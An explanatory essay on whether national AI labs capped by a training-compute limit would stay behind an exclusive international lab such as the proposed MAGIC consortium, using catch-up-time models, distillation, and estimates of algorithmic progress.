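# Would capped national AI labs stay behind an exclusive international lab?

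## What a two-tier regime is and what it means to stay below

A two-tier regime for artificial intelligence (AI) is a proposed international arrangement in which one laboratory, run jointly by many states, may build the most capable AI systems, while every other laboratory must keep its training compute below a legal limit. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The international laboratory is called the top lab, the limit is called the cap, and the national and private laboratories under it are called the capped labs.

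No government has created such a regime. Anyone who proposes one has to assume that a limit on compute will keep the capped labs behind. That assumption is open to doubt because developers keep learning to get more out of the same compute, so a lab that obeys the cap will probably build a better model next year than it did this year.

### The MAGIC proposal

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is an early and fairly detailed version of the idea. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The paper proposes one highly secure facility with a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. The consortium's member states would forbid everyone else to carry out a training run (the long computation that produces a model) above a set amount of compute. Each state would order the cloud companies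 on its territory, which rent machines to almost all AI developers, to block oversized runs, and the states would verify one another's enforcement. Because chips grow cheaper and more powerful, in the long run members would also track advanced AI chips and withhold them from countries that stay out or break the rules.

In a 2023 footnote, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest a limit of 10^24 FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, chose the same figure for a later draft agreement. According to MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, a training run of that size would cost around a million dollars. It would use about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese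 model from January 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, estimates that the largest known run, for the model Grok 4, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or five hundred times the suggested cap. A regime that adopted this cap today would hold national labs well below models that companies have already built.

The companion paper, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), divides AI development into three bands. It addresses the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023, though its current text carries a later date. Miotti calls the upper limit the moratorium threshold and again recommends setting it at 10^24 FLOP, which he describes as around the size of ChatGPT. Only MAGIC may develop AI above that threshold. Between it and a lower limit, the danger threshold, a company may train a model only if it first gives a MAGIC-certified regulator positive evidence that the risks are acceptably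 low. MAGIC does not intervene below the danger threshold, where Miotti places the great majority of AI work. The cap in a two-tier regime corresponds to the moratorium threshold, so a capped lab can work in both of the lower bands, with a regulator overseeing its work in the higher of the two.

MAGIC itself would set the moratorium threshold and revise it as methods improve, and the signatories would meet at least once a year to discuss changes. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, supplies a draft text for the legal side. The two possible errors in setting the number have very different costs. A cap that is too high lets dangerous systems appear outside the top lab, and a cap that is too low stops harmless work. (*Taking control* attaches these consequences the other way round, apparently by a slip.)

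### Why its authors want a gap

MAGIC is meant to let one lab go slowly. Hausenloy and colleagues would have it start with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, and look for designs whose behaviour researchers can understand and bound. It would enlarge its models only after showing that they are safe, and would stop building if it could not show this. Safer designs may be less capable, and in open competition the less safe product tends to win customers. A ban on everyone else removes that competition, so the top lab can work cautiously without falling behind. Miotti likewise argues that the cap lets MAGIC do its research without a race.

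The remaining reason is that a sufficiently capable system might be dangerous whoever trains it, including the outsiders. Developers learn what a model can do only once they have trained it, which is MIRI's reason for setting limits in FLOP. An inspector can estimate the compute of a planned run before it starts, whereas a test of capability may come too late.

One objection to exempting an international lab is that, if nobody knows how to build such systems safely, the exemption only moves the danger there. The MAGIC plan responds with its rule about stopping, whose value depends on whether the lab would obey it. The plan's reasons for the regime require different kinds of separation. Avoiding a race requires that no rival come close to the top lab, while safety from outside systems requires that no rival reach a certain level, however far ahead the top lab may be by then.

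### What the cap limits and what it leaves free

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields. It rises as researchers find better training methods and assemble better data. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write the relation as p = f(b), where b is the compute budget, p is performance and f is the state of the art in methods. As f improves over time, the same compute budget yields higher performance.

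That improvement lowers the compute needed to reach a given capability and raises the capability that a given amount of compute can reach. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates both effects. Pilz and colleagues call the first the access effect, since more and more actors can afford a given capability, and the second the performance effect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a common estimate that efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a model that needed 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

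Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, a run of 10^24 FLOP with the new method achieves the same result as a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP with the old one. The cap restricts only training compute. This is why the Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* recommends that any such threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. Cheaper hardware does not raise the legal limit, because the cap is set in operations, not dollars. But it does allow more labs to afford a run at the cap, and it makes an illegal run cheaper.

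A capped lab can also gain capability without discovering anything, through distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of a stronger one (the teacher). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which researchers fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system. Distillation can also save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. A cap that counts only the student's own training run leaves out the compute the top lab used to train the teacher. But distillation needs an existing teacher, so by itself it cannot carry a student past the state of the art.

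How much a capped lab can learn in this way depends on how the top lab shares its models. A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its answers. If a developer releases them, anyone can run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. If the developer instead sells access through an application programming interface (API), the weights stay on its computers, and users send requests and receive only the answers. The developer can then watch for abuse and cut users off, but users can still train other models on the answers they receive.

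If the top lab in a two-tier regime released its weights, the capped labs would have its model the same day and would not need to distil anything. If it sold access instead, they could still distil the model from its outputs, but this would be slower and easier to detect. MAGIC would begin more cautiously, by sharing scientific results such as medical discoveries after a safety check. But Hausenloy and colleagues expect member states to eventually deploy general-purpose systems for economic gain, and the capped labs could then copy those systems' outputs.

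### Two meanings of "staying below"

Relative separation means that the international lab stays ahead of the capped national labs, whatever level both have reached. An absolute ceiling is a fixed level of capability that the capped labs must never reach. In everyday talk, people use "below" for both, but a regime can keep the international lab ahead and still let the capped labs reach the ceiling.

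Suppose the cap is 10^24 FLOP and the top lab trains with 10^26 FLOP, so the compute ratio (the top lab's training compute divided by the cap) is 100. Algorithmic efficiency triples every year in both tiers, while the cap and the top lab's budget stay fixed. Also suppose that a model becomes able to help an amateur make a biological weapon once its effective compute, measured relative to year-0 methods, passes 10^26 FLOP. All the numbers are illustrative, and measured rates of algorithmic progress vary widely.

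| Year | Capped lab, effective FLOP | Top lab, effective FLOP | Top lab's lead | Capped lab past the danger level? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^26 | 100 times | No |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^26 | 100 times | No |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 8.1 × 10^27 | 100 times | No |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 2.4 × 10^28 | 100 times | Yes |

The top lab's lead never shrinks, but a capped lab that obeys the law can build the dangerous model a little over four years after the start. This delay is the catch-up time, the period a capped lab needs to reach the top lab's current level. To keep the capped lab from building the model after that, the cap would have to fall by two thirds every year. By year nine, it would be about 5 × 10^21 FLOP. MIRI's draft starts monitoring at 10^22 FLOP, a threshold set high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, so a falling cap would before long restrict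 quite ordinary computing.

Pilz and colleagues describe a similar case with three actors, each with a constant budget: a large investor in compute, a middling one and an individual. As efficiency improves, the large investor is the first to reach "Capability X", followed by the middling actor and then the individual. By the time the individual gets there, the large investor has reached much higher performance. The order of the three never changes, even though all of them eventually have X.

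The kind of separation a regime needs depends on the danger. Where a stronger model can protect against weaker ones, a lasting lead may be enough. In computer security, for example, the top lab could find and repair software flaws before a weaker system exploited them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works in every field. Even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Only an absolute ceiling helps against dangers of that kind.

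MAGIC could also lose its lead by being cautious. If the top lab in the example stopped at its year-0 model because it could not show that a larger one was safe, a capped lab would catch up in the same four years unless the cap was lowered. Hausenloy and colleagues do say that MAGIC should lower the cap over time as efficiency improves, and the slower the top lab goes, the more its lead depends on that provision.

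### Four forces that close the gap

Better algorithms raise algorithmic efficiency for every lab that learns of them, without changing the compute ratio. If both tiers gain equally, the relative separation remains, but the capped labs eventually exceed any absolute ceiling, as in the table. The gains may be unequal, however. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes an improvement by a function f(C), where a run with the new method needs only C/f(C) operations to match a run of C operations with the old one. If f grows with C, large runs gain more than small ones. Such scale-dependent progress would favour the top lab, and a discovery could then widen the gap even after every lab had adopted it.

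Staff movement shortens the diffusion delay, the time between the top lab's discovery of a method and its use by capped labs. Pilz and colleagues observed in 2023 that leading companies had become reluctant to publish even basic details of their models, and that efficiency improvements were spreading mainly through employees who changed companies. MAGIC's scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements with penalties that include prison, and non-compete clauses would bar them from similar projects after they left. Hausenloy and colleagues also propose vetting research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states. MAGIC's safety work might include getting the same capability from smaller opaque models, and they worry that others could use those techniques to make the largest models far stronger. The techniques would be at least as useful to a capped lab, because it needs ways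 to get more capability from a smaller model.

Distillation gives a capped lab capabilities it did not have to discover, by training its model to copy what the top lab's model can do. The capped lab does not learn how the top lab built its model, so the cap, the compute ratio and the diffusion delay for methods can all stay the same. A regime that lost no employees and leaked no algorithms would still be exposed to distillation if it sold access to its models.

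Capped labs and their governments can lobby to change the cap. If they win a tenfold increase, a compute ratio of 100 immediately falls to 10. If the regime sets an absolute ceiling that depends on regular cuts to the cap, blocking those cuts is enough to undermine it. Because effective compute is the product of compute and efficiency, a lab whose cap doubles while its efficiency triples has six times as much effective compute as before.

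### The evidence available

No two-tier regime exists to observe, so all the evidence is indirect, and each kind addresses a different part of the question. Mathematical models show which outcomes follow from which assumptions, for instance that equal access to new methods preserves the order of the labs. They cannot show whether the assumptions hold. Measurements of algorithmic progress supply the rates that such models need, but the estimates vary widely. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a range of 16 to 60 times a year, compared with the older figure of three. All the estimates describe a period in which no law limited the compute available for research. Distillation experiments can show how much of a teacher's ability passes to a student and at what cost, but not how well a top lab could guard its outputs.

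The gap between today's leading and following developers is the closest thing to a direct observation. Bengio and colleagues report that the best closed-weight models are less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. It would be unsafe to assume the same lead in a two-tier world. The gap could be larger, because today's followers face no cap, or smaller, because today's leaders are racing whereas MAGIC would deliberately hold back.

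The record of staff moves between organisations shows how quickly know-how travels with people and how much contracts slow it. The history of exemptions from other legal limits shows how well such limits hold once the parties they bind press for relief. Both kinds of evidence come largely from other industries and treaties, so applying them to AI labs relies on analogy. The texts of draft agreements show which of the four forces the drafters foresaw and what powers an international body would have to resist them. Only the historical record can hint at whether states would let that body use those powers.

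## What mathematical models say about the gap

Mathematical models of the gap assume that a lab's capability depends on its compute, and that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls every year. This reasoning was first applied to data. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) examines what would happen to large technology companies if AI systems could learn from fewer examples. It finds that small rivals could do with a little data what used to take a lot, but that a large company would also improve by applying the better method to its larger stock of data. If everyone has the same algorithms, the companies therefore keep their ranking.

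Pilz and colleagues extended the argument from data to compute. Their version resembles a two-tier regime closely enough to show which parts of the analysis a cap would change.

### Access, performance and ceilings

In their model, hardware price-performance determines how many operations a dollar buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines how much performance those operations yield. Improving either one lowers the cost of reaching a given performance (the access effect) and raises the performance a given budget can buy (the performance effect). For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021, while $1,000 bought a better classifier in 2021 than in 2017.

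If the cap is set in FLOP, a national lab already at the limit can improve its largest model only through better algorithms, while the international lab also benefits from cheaper chips.

Being ahead can still stop mattering where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and a lab that spends a thousand times more on the problem today gains almost nothing. In such a field the access effect continues while the performance effect fades, so followers close in on a leader that can barely improve. Some ceilings are technical, because the training data contain nothing more to learn, and others are practical. For example, a voice-controlled device that has to recognise thirty commands does not become more useful when its model learns rare words. Pilz and colleagues add that steeply diminishing returns would work much like a ceiling.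 But they also point to contests such as financial trading and litigation, where even a very small advantage can decide who wins.

The basic model rests on three assumptions, all of which its authors later relax:

- Each actor's spending on compute stays constant.
- Every actor gets each efficiency improvement at the same time.
- An actor has only the capabilities of models it trained itself.

A cap changes only the assumption about spending. Any lab that has reached the limit must by law keep its compute constant, while the top lab can grow. Growth in the open market has already favoured the leaders. OpenAI spent about $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4 three years later. The cap does not affect how methods spread, which depends on secrecy and on where researchers work. It also does not stop a capped lab from using, copying or stealing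 the top lab's models.

### The catch-up time

We can calculate a time from the model by adding two quantities, the factor g by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year and the diffusion delay d in years. We again measure effective compute relative to year-0 methods, so the top lab's effective compute today equals its training compute.

After t years, a capped lab works with the methods that the top lab had at t − d. If it trains at the cap, its effective compute is the cap multiplied by g^(t − d). It matches the top lab's present level when this product equals the top lab's present compute, which happens when g^(t − d) equals the compute ratio. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

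catch-up time = d + ln(compute ratio) / ln(g)

Suppose the cap is 10^27 FLOP, about twice the compute of Grok 4. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which prohibit training above a limit. Those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so this example uses the most permissive. Suppose the top lab trains with 10^28 FLOP, making the compute ratio 10, and that methods spread immediately, so d = 0. If efficiency triples each year (g = 3), the catch-up time is 2.30 / 1.10, or about 2.1 years. At g = 10 it is exactly one year, and at g = 60 it is about seven months. These values of g span the range of published estimates cited in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026).

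The lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, so each further tenfold increase in the ratio adds only 2.1 years at g = 3 and seven months at g = 60. The diffusion delay adds directly to the lead, so a top lab that keeps its methods secret for a year gains a year whatever the value of g. To gain the same year from compute, it would need three times as much at g = 3 and sixty times as much at g = 60. The faster methods improve, the more the lead depends on secrecy. The evidence on staff movement bears on how long secrets last.

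### When the top lab keeps growing

If the compute ratio stays at 10 and g stays at 3, the catch-up time is 2.1 years both today and a decade from now. A constant ratio is therefore enough for relative separation, and the lead does not have to widen. But the lead in time also depends on the pace of research. If g rose from 3 to 60 without anyone breaking or changing a rule, the same tenfold ratio would give a lead of seven months instead of two years.

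The international lab could also widen the ratio between its compute and the cap. If the cap stays at 10^27 FLOP while the lab's compute grows fourfold a year, the ratio also grows fourfold a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites a similar growth rate, 4.1-fold a year, for notable models.

| Year | Top lab's training compute, FLOP | Compute ratio | Catch-up time at g = 3 | At g = 10 | At g = 60 |
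|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^28 | 10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 year | 0.6 years |
| 1 | 4 × 10^28 | 40 | 3.4 years | 1.6 years | 0.9 years |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^29 | 160 | 4.6 years | 2.2 years | 1.2 years |
| 3 | 6.4 × 10^29 | 640 | 5.9 years | 2.8 years | 1.6 years |

Over three years at g = 3, the catch-up time rises from 2.1 to about 5.9 years. That requires a training run about 1,300 times the size of Grok 4's. Pilz and colleagues expect large investors to sustain exponential growth for only a limited time. Once the growth stops, the catch-up time stays constant as long as g does not change.

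The date on which a capped lab reaches a given capability depends on the cap, g and d, but not on the top lab's compute. Suppose a dangerous capability appears at an effective compute of 10^29 FLOP. At g = 3, a capped lab reaches it after 4.2 years. A top lab with constant compute reaches it after 2.1 years, and one whose compute grows fourfold a year reaches it after about 11 months. Growth in the top lab's compute therefore raises the warning time between the two labs from 2.1 to 3.3 years, but only because the top lab builds the dangerous system earlier.

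The value of that trade depends on how the top lab uses the time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) suggests that a safety-minded organisation might invest heavily so that it could study powerful systems well before everyone has them. But a lab that must prove safety before each enlargement, as MAGIC's rule requires, cannot promise to grow fourfold a year.

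### How fast the cap would have to fall

To enforce an absolute ceiling, a regime has to lower the compute cap each year by g, the factor by which efficiency grows. If capped labs must never exceed an effective compute of 10^27 FLOP, measured in year-0 methods, and new methods reach them immediately, the cap after t years can be at most 10^27 / g^t FLOP.

In three years, the cap drops from 10^27 FLOP to about 3.7 × 10^25 at g = 3, to 10^24 at g = 10, and to about 4.6 × 10^21 at g = 60. The cap at g = 10 equals the strictest limit in any of the proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares. The cap at g = 60 is below the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would begin to monitor training. At g = 3, the cap would take a little over eleven years to reach 4.6 × 10^21 FLOP.

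Secrecy helps less here than it does with the lead. If capped labs always use methods that are d years old, the cap can be g^d times higher at every date, but it still has to fall at the same rate. A leak that brought the capped labs up to date would immediately eliminate that extra allowance.

A regime that revises the cap once a year has to set it low enough to be safe with the methods that will exist in December. If g = 3, the cap has to start each year at a third of the level that would be safe in January, and if g = 60, at a sixtieth.

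Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, describes the same problem for an international halt and adds a physical one. As the compute needed for a dangerous model falls, small, unmonitored clusters of chips become enough to build it. If one consumer graphics card were ever enough, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. He concludes that governments would likely need some restrictions on research itself to restrain AI for more than a few months. MIRI favours a halt, but the conclusion does not depend on that. At g = 60, the cap has to fall by almost two-thirds every three months, and few treaty limits could be renegotiated that quickly. At g = 3, it has to fall by only about a quarter every three months, so a regime could manage for longer without controlling research.

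Such restrictions would also have weaknesses. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. This is practical while only a small number of people can advance the frontier, but researchers could move to states that refuse to cooperate. This monitoring would also miss most of the research if AI systems did it.

### Whether progress would continue under a cap

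The formula treats g as a number that no lab or law can influence. In practice, researchers find better methods by running experiments, which need compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model algorithmic progress as depending only on the compute spent on experiments and on how hard new ideas have become to find. In their model, the long-run growth rate of efficiency is proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If experimental compute stopped growing everywhere, efficiency would keep improving, but more and more slowly, so the cap would need smaller cuts each year.

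A two-tier regime would not bring that about. The cap limits the compute for each model, so a capped lab can run as many smaller experiments as it can pay for, and the top lab is exempt. Under this model, rapid growth at the top lab may even have a drawback. More experiments there mean faster progress in methods, and once those methods spread, the capped labs reach every threshold sooner. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their central assumption, that compute is the only scarce input, is contestable. It rules out a future in which AI researchers speed up progress without more chips.

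An earlier paper, *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), examines more directly what a cap would prevent. It estimates the compute used to develop each of 36 innovations that went into training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two prominent open models. Researchers could have developed about half of them with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model. Nine of the 36 needed a negligible number of operations, although some of these needed many chips for a short time.

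The estimates leave out failed experiments and later work to confirm that an idea works at scale, so researchers used more compute than the figures show. But they could probably have used less if compute had been scarce. The compute used to develop new innovations was growing about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median innovation that uses significant compute would use about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. A cap of 10^24 FLOP might then slow research, while a cap of 10^27 FLOP would be a thousand times too high to affect the median case. The cap therefore affects both g and the compute ratio, and a permissive cap is worse for both.

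Using a single g for both tiers may also be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that efficiency gains depend on scale, so a g measured on the largest models could overstate capped labs' gains.

The formula is least reliable if the top lab stops. It assumes that methods continue to improve at the same rate, but the capped labs may have been getting most of their methods from the top lab. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models this case for two rival countries. The follower advances through its own research, at speed a, and through diffusion, which closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts with a gap of G, the follower needs (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months to catch up. Diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy.

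In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs twelve months to catch a halted leader, because about 81% of the follower's initial progress came from the leader. The inputs are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan does not present them as measurements. A lab like MAGIC might halt for safety reasons, and the catch-up formula would understate how long it stays ahead if the capped labs relied mainly on its discoveries.

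In the same model, if both countries pause while their stocks of chips keep growing, a follower that secretly resumes work catches up faster the longer the pause has lasted. It takes 8.6 months after a one-year pause and 5.7 months after a two-year pause. Gan's follower has no legal limit on its training runs, so these times do not apply to a capped lab. But a cap on single runs would not prevent capped labs from accumulating chips for research. Slowing down is safer for the leader than stopping, because the follower never overtakes a leader that advances at least as fast as the follower's own research. If the leader's speed is constant, the gap settles at a fixed size, which is smaller when diffusion is faster.

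### Bounded and unbounded measures of capability

Everything so far measures the gap in compute, effective compute or time. The gap that matters for a regime is in what the models can do, and a large lead in compute may produce only a very small lead in capability.

Gundlach and colleagues start from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of a text. They use a standard formula in which loss equals 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where C is effective compute. Loss cannot fall below 1.7, however much compute is used, because human writing is never fully predictable. They compare developers at the frontier, whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year, with a developer that spends $1,000 on training every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better algorithms. The difference in loss widens at first, peaks after a little over three years, and then shrinks, even though the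 leaders' advantage in compute keeps growing. With an older formula, in which loss falls more slowly as compute grows, the difference peaks after about ten years.

The same formula gives a similar result for the two-tier example. With g = 3, a fixed cap of 10^27 FLOP and a top lab that starts at 10^28 and grows fourfold a year, the difference in loss starts at 0.021, peaks at 0.027 after about two years and falls to 0.012 by year ten. By then the top lab would have a million times its starting compute, and the catch-up time would have risen from 2.1 years to almost fifteen. The calculation goes far beyond the training runs used to fit the formula, so only the directions of these trends deserve any trust. The difference in loss eventually shrinks even though the catch-up time keeps growing, because there is less and less loss left to remove.

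The paper's empirical evidence is weaker than its theory. On MMLU-Pro, a test of exam-style questions, the best models in a fixed low price range have come much closer to the best models overall. But that comparison groups models by the price of using them, whereas a cap limits the compute used to train them. A comparison using model size as a rough stand-in for training compute was inconclusive, though the gap appeared steady or growing.

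Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that the argument covers newer training methods. The argument depends on the assumption that a model learns to imitate a fixed body of human text, which contains only so much to learn. A model that learns by trial and error, or from data it generates itself, may keep gaining abilities that no text contains. A tiny difference in overall loss can also hide a large difference in skill, because few words in a large body of text depend on a skill such as elementary arithmetic.

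*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, July 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, examines which measures behave like loss. It covers any measure that rises smoothly with effective training compute, or at least never falls. The paper compares two hypothetical developers whose effective compute grows exponentially, one faster than the other. A measure is "meek" if the difference between their scores tends to zero over time, and "mighty" if it does not.

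A bounded measure, one with a maximum such as 100%, is always meek, because both developers approach the same limit even if one is slower. An unbounded measure is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The proof also requires the measure's growth to be reasonably regular.

The double logarithm comes from the exponential growth of compute. If one developer's compute grows b-fold a year and the other's a-fold, the logarithms of their compute after t years are roughly t × log b and t × log a. The difference between these logarithms keeps growing, but their ratio settles at log b / log a. Taking a second logarithm turns that fixed ratio into a fixed difference. The gap therefore settles at a constant on a measure that grows exactly like log log C, and closes on one that grows more slowly. A lasting lead requires very little growth in the measure,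 since squaring a training run's compute, from 10^27 to 10^54 FLOP, adds only 0.69 to log log C.

The theorem assumes that the leader's compute grows faster than the follower's. If the ratio of their compute stays fixed instead, the gap closes more easily, disappearing on any regular measure that grows more slowly than the plain logarithm of compute.

Two common measures of the same skill fall on opposite sides of the log log boundary. The success rate on a fixed task falls below it because the rate cannot exceed 100%. The other measure, the length of task a model can complete, has no maximum. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures length by the time a task takes a person, and records the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Whitfill and colleagues tested how this length depends on training compute, using two families of models whose members differ in size but share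 the same algorithms. Task length rose roughly as a power of compute over about four orders of magnitude, and a power law is far above the boundary. Growth levelled off somewhat for the largest models, and Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

The two measures can diverge because long tasks consist of many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and one wrong step spoils the task. It then has an even chance of completing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.9% per step, it has an even chance of completing a task of about 693 steps, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step increases the task length tenfold. Tucker and colleagues similarly noted in 2020 that raising the success rate from 99% to 99.9% increases the expected number of tasks before an error from 99 to 999.

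Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a leader and a developer on a fixed budget that start level with GPT-4 in March 2023. The leader's task length doubles every seven months. The other developer follows the same path at about 55% of the speed. Their published formulas give these values:

| Years after start | Leader's success on a one-hour task | Fixed-budget developer's success | Leader's task length | Fixed-budget developer's task length |
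|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 83% | 49% | 6 hours | 1 hour |
| 6 | 98% | 80% | 120 hours | 5 hours |
| 12 | over 99.9% | 99% | 150,000 hours | 250 hours |

The lead on the one-hour task falls from 34 percentage points to less than one, while the lead in task length grows from 5 hours to about 75 years of one person's work. The paper describes these figures as stylised and does not offer them as forecasts. A capped lab would progress more slowly than the fixed-budget developer, because under a limit set in FLOP, cheaper chips would not let it use more compute on its largest model.

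They also warn against reading the theorem as a prediction about the near future. On a bounded measure, two developers who start at the same level first diverge and only later converge, and the gap may stay wide long enough to matter for policy. Leaders who keep their methods secret would keep it wide for longer, but the argument would fail only if shared progress stopped completely. Some rewards also go to whoever is ahead, however small the margin. A government contract for the best model is one example, and a race between labs is somewhat similar. So even on a bounded measure, a top lab that stays narrowly ahead might discourage rivals from racing.

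### What this means for dangerous capabilities

Fogelson and colleagues conclude that, for capabilities measured on a scale with a maximum, compute controls only delay a restricted developer, which eventually catches up if it still benefits from some steady rate of progress. Gundlach and colleagues call the period before that happens a "governance window", in which a few large developers hold the advantage and regulators can concentrate on them. They doubt that limits on total compute would be enough to keep frontier capabilities from spreading afterwards, and suggest that governments might have to regulate data, algorithms or research breakthroughs.

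Many dangers probably belong in this class. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a biological weapon, most of the danger is already present. The same may be true of reproducing a known software vulnerability or automating a phishing campaign. Other dangerous capabilities have no obvious maximum, such as how many targets an attacker can handle at once, how fast an attack runs, or how well it adapts to an active defender. For these, a lead in compute can remain an advantage.

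If AI becomes dangerous once it crosses a capability threshold, the delay equals the catch-up time when the top lab crosses that threshold. If the top lab crossed it at the start of the worked example, governments would have 2.1 years to prepare at g = 3 and about seven months at g = 60.

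## Measurements of how fast algorithms improve

The catch-up time depends on how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and published estimates of that rate differ at least twentyfold. To estimate the rate, researchers need the training compute, capability and release date of many models. Developers often don't disclose training compute, and most capability tests stop being useful within a year or two because new models answer almost every question correctly. Some studies fit a formula to all the released models with usable data. Others pick a level of capability and fit a line to the models that reached it with less and less compute. A few researchers train old and new designs themselves, which allows cleaner comparisons but only at small scale.

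### Estimates from released models

For some time the standard figure was a threefold gain per year, from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's loss from its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D. They then let better methods shrink both sources of error exponentially over time:

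loss = E + (A / N^α) × e^(−at) + (B / D^β) × e^(−bt)

Here t is the number of years since the start of the data, and E is the loss that no model can get below. The rates a and b show how quickly better methods improve a model of fixed size trained on a fixed amount of text. Fitted to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, the formula implies that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. Over that period, efficiency rose about 22,000-fold.

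The estimate covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out post-training, the later stages that make it a useful assistant or problem-solver. It also assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any moment, which is false. According to Epoch AI, Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the result badly in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. With updated data, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 64 times a year.

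*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single capability scale, so its measurements don't depend on any one short-lived test. It assumes that capability equals k × log(compute) + b, where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. Three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, give an average k of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

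Small changes in k have a large effect on this result. The Llama 3.1 family alone implies a twentyfold gain, and estimates across the three families range from 1 to 50. As a check, the researchers looked for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. Those comparisons gave savings of 2 to 400 times a year, with a median of about 10, but the researchers call the method "quite unreliable". Each line is based on at most 12 models. The researchers also note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the gain would be 5^12, or about 240 million times.

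The same data show how much models improved at constant compute, which is a more direct guide to a capped lab's prospects. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on the capability scale, about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. At constant compute, the fitted model implies a gain of around 0.3 units a year, and direct comparisons give a median of 0.4. A lab that never enlarged its training runs would therefore have advanced more than half as fast as the frontier. Under the study's conversion from capability to task length, the length of the tasks its models could complete would roughly triple each year, compared with a nearly eightfold increase at the frontier.

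MIRI's higher estimate comes from models released between 2023 and 2025 and includes post-training. For each of several capability levels, the author fitted a line through the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model. The median line gives a 16-fold gain a year. An average weighted by the author's judgement gives 60-fold, so the compute needed for a given capability halves every two months. Barnett's *The Closing Window* cites a range of 3 to 60, which runs from the older pre-training figure to this average. The MIRI author does not expect 60-fold gains to continue, and forecast a 20-fold gain for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

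### Why the estimates differ

Estimates disagree partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues' data end before the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI cites an estimate that early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics tests as models without reasoning would have done with about ten times as much training compute. A study that includes reasoning models will therefore find faster progress.

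Distillation also inflates some figures, because studies typically count only the compute used to train the student model. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes models known to be distilled, but developers often don't disclose distillation. A reader of MIRI's full post thought its figure was too high for catch-up progress and that threefold was too low.

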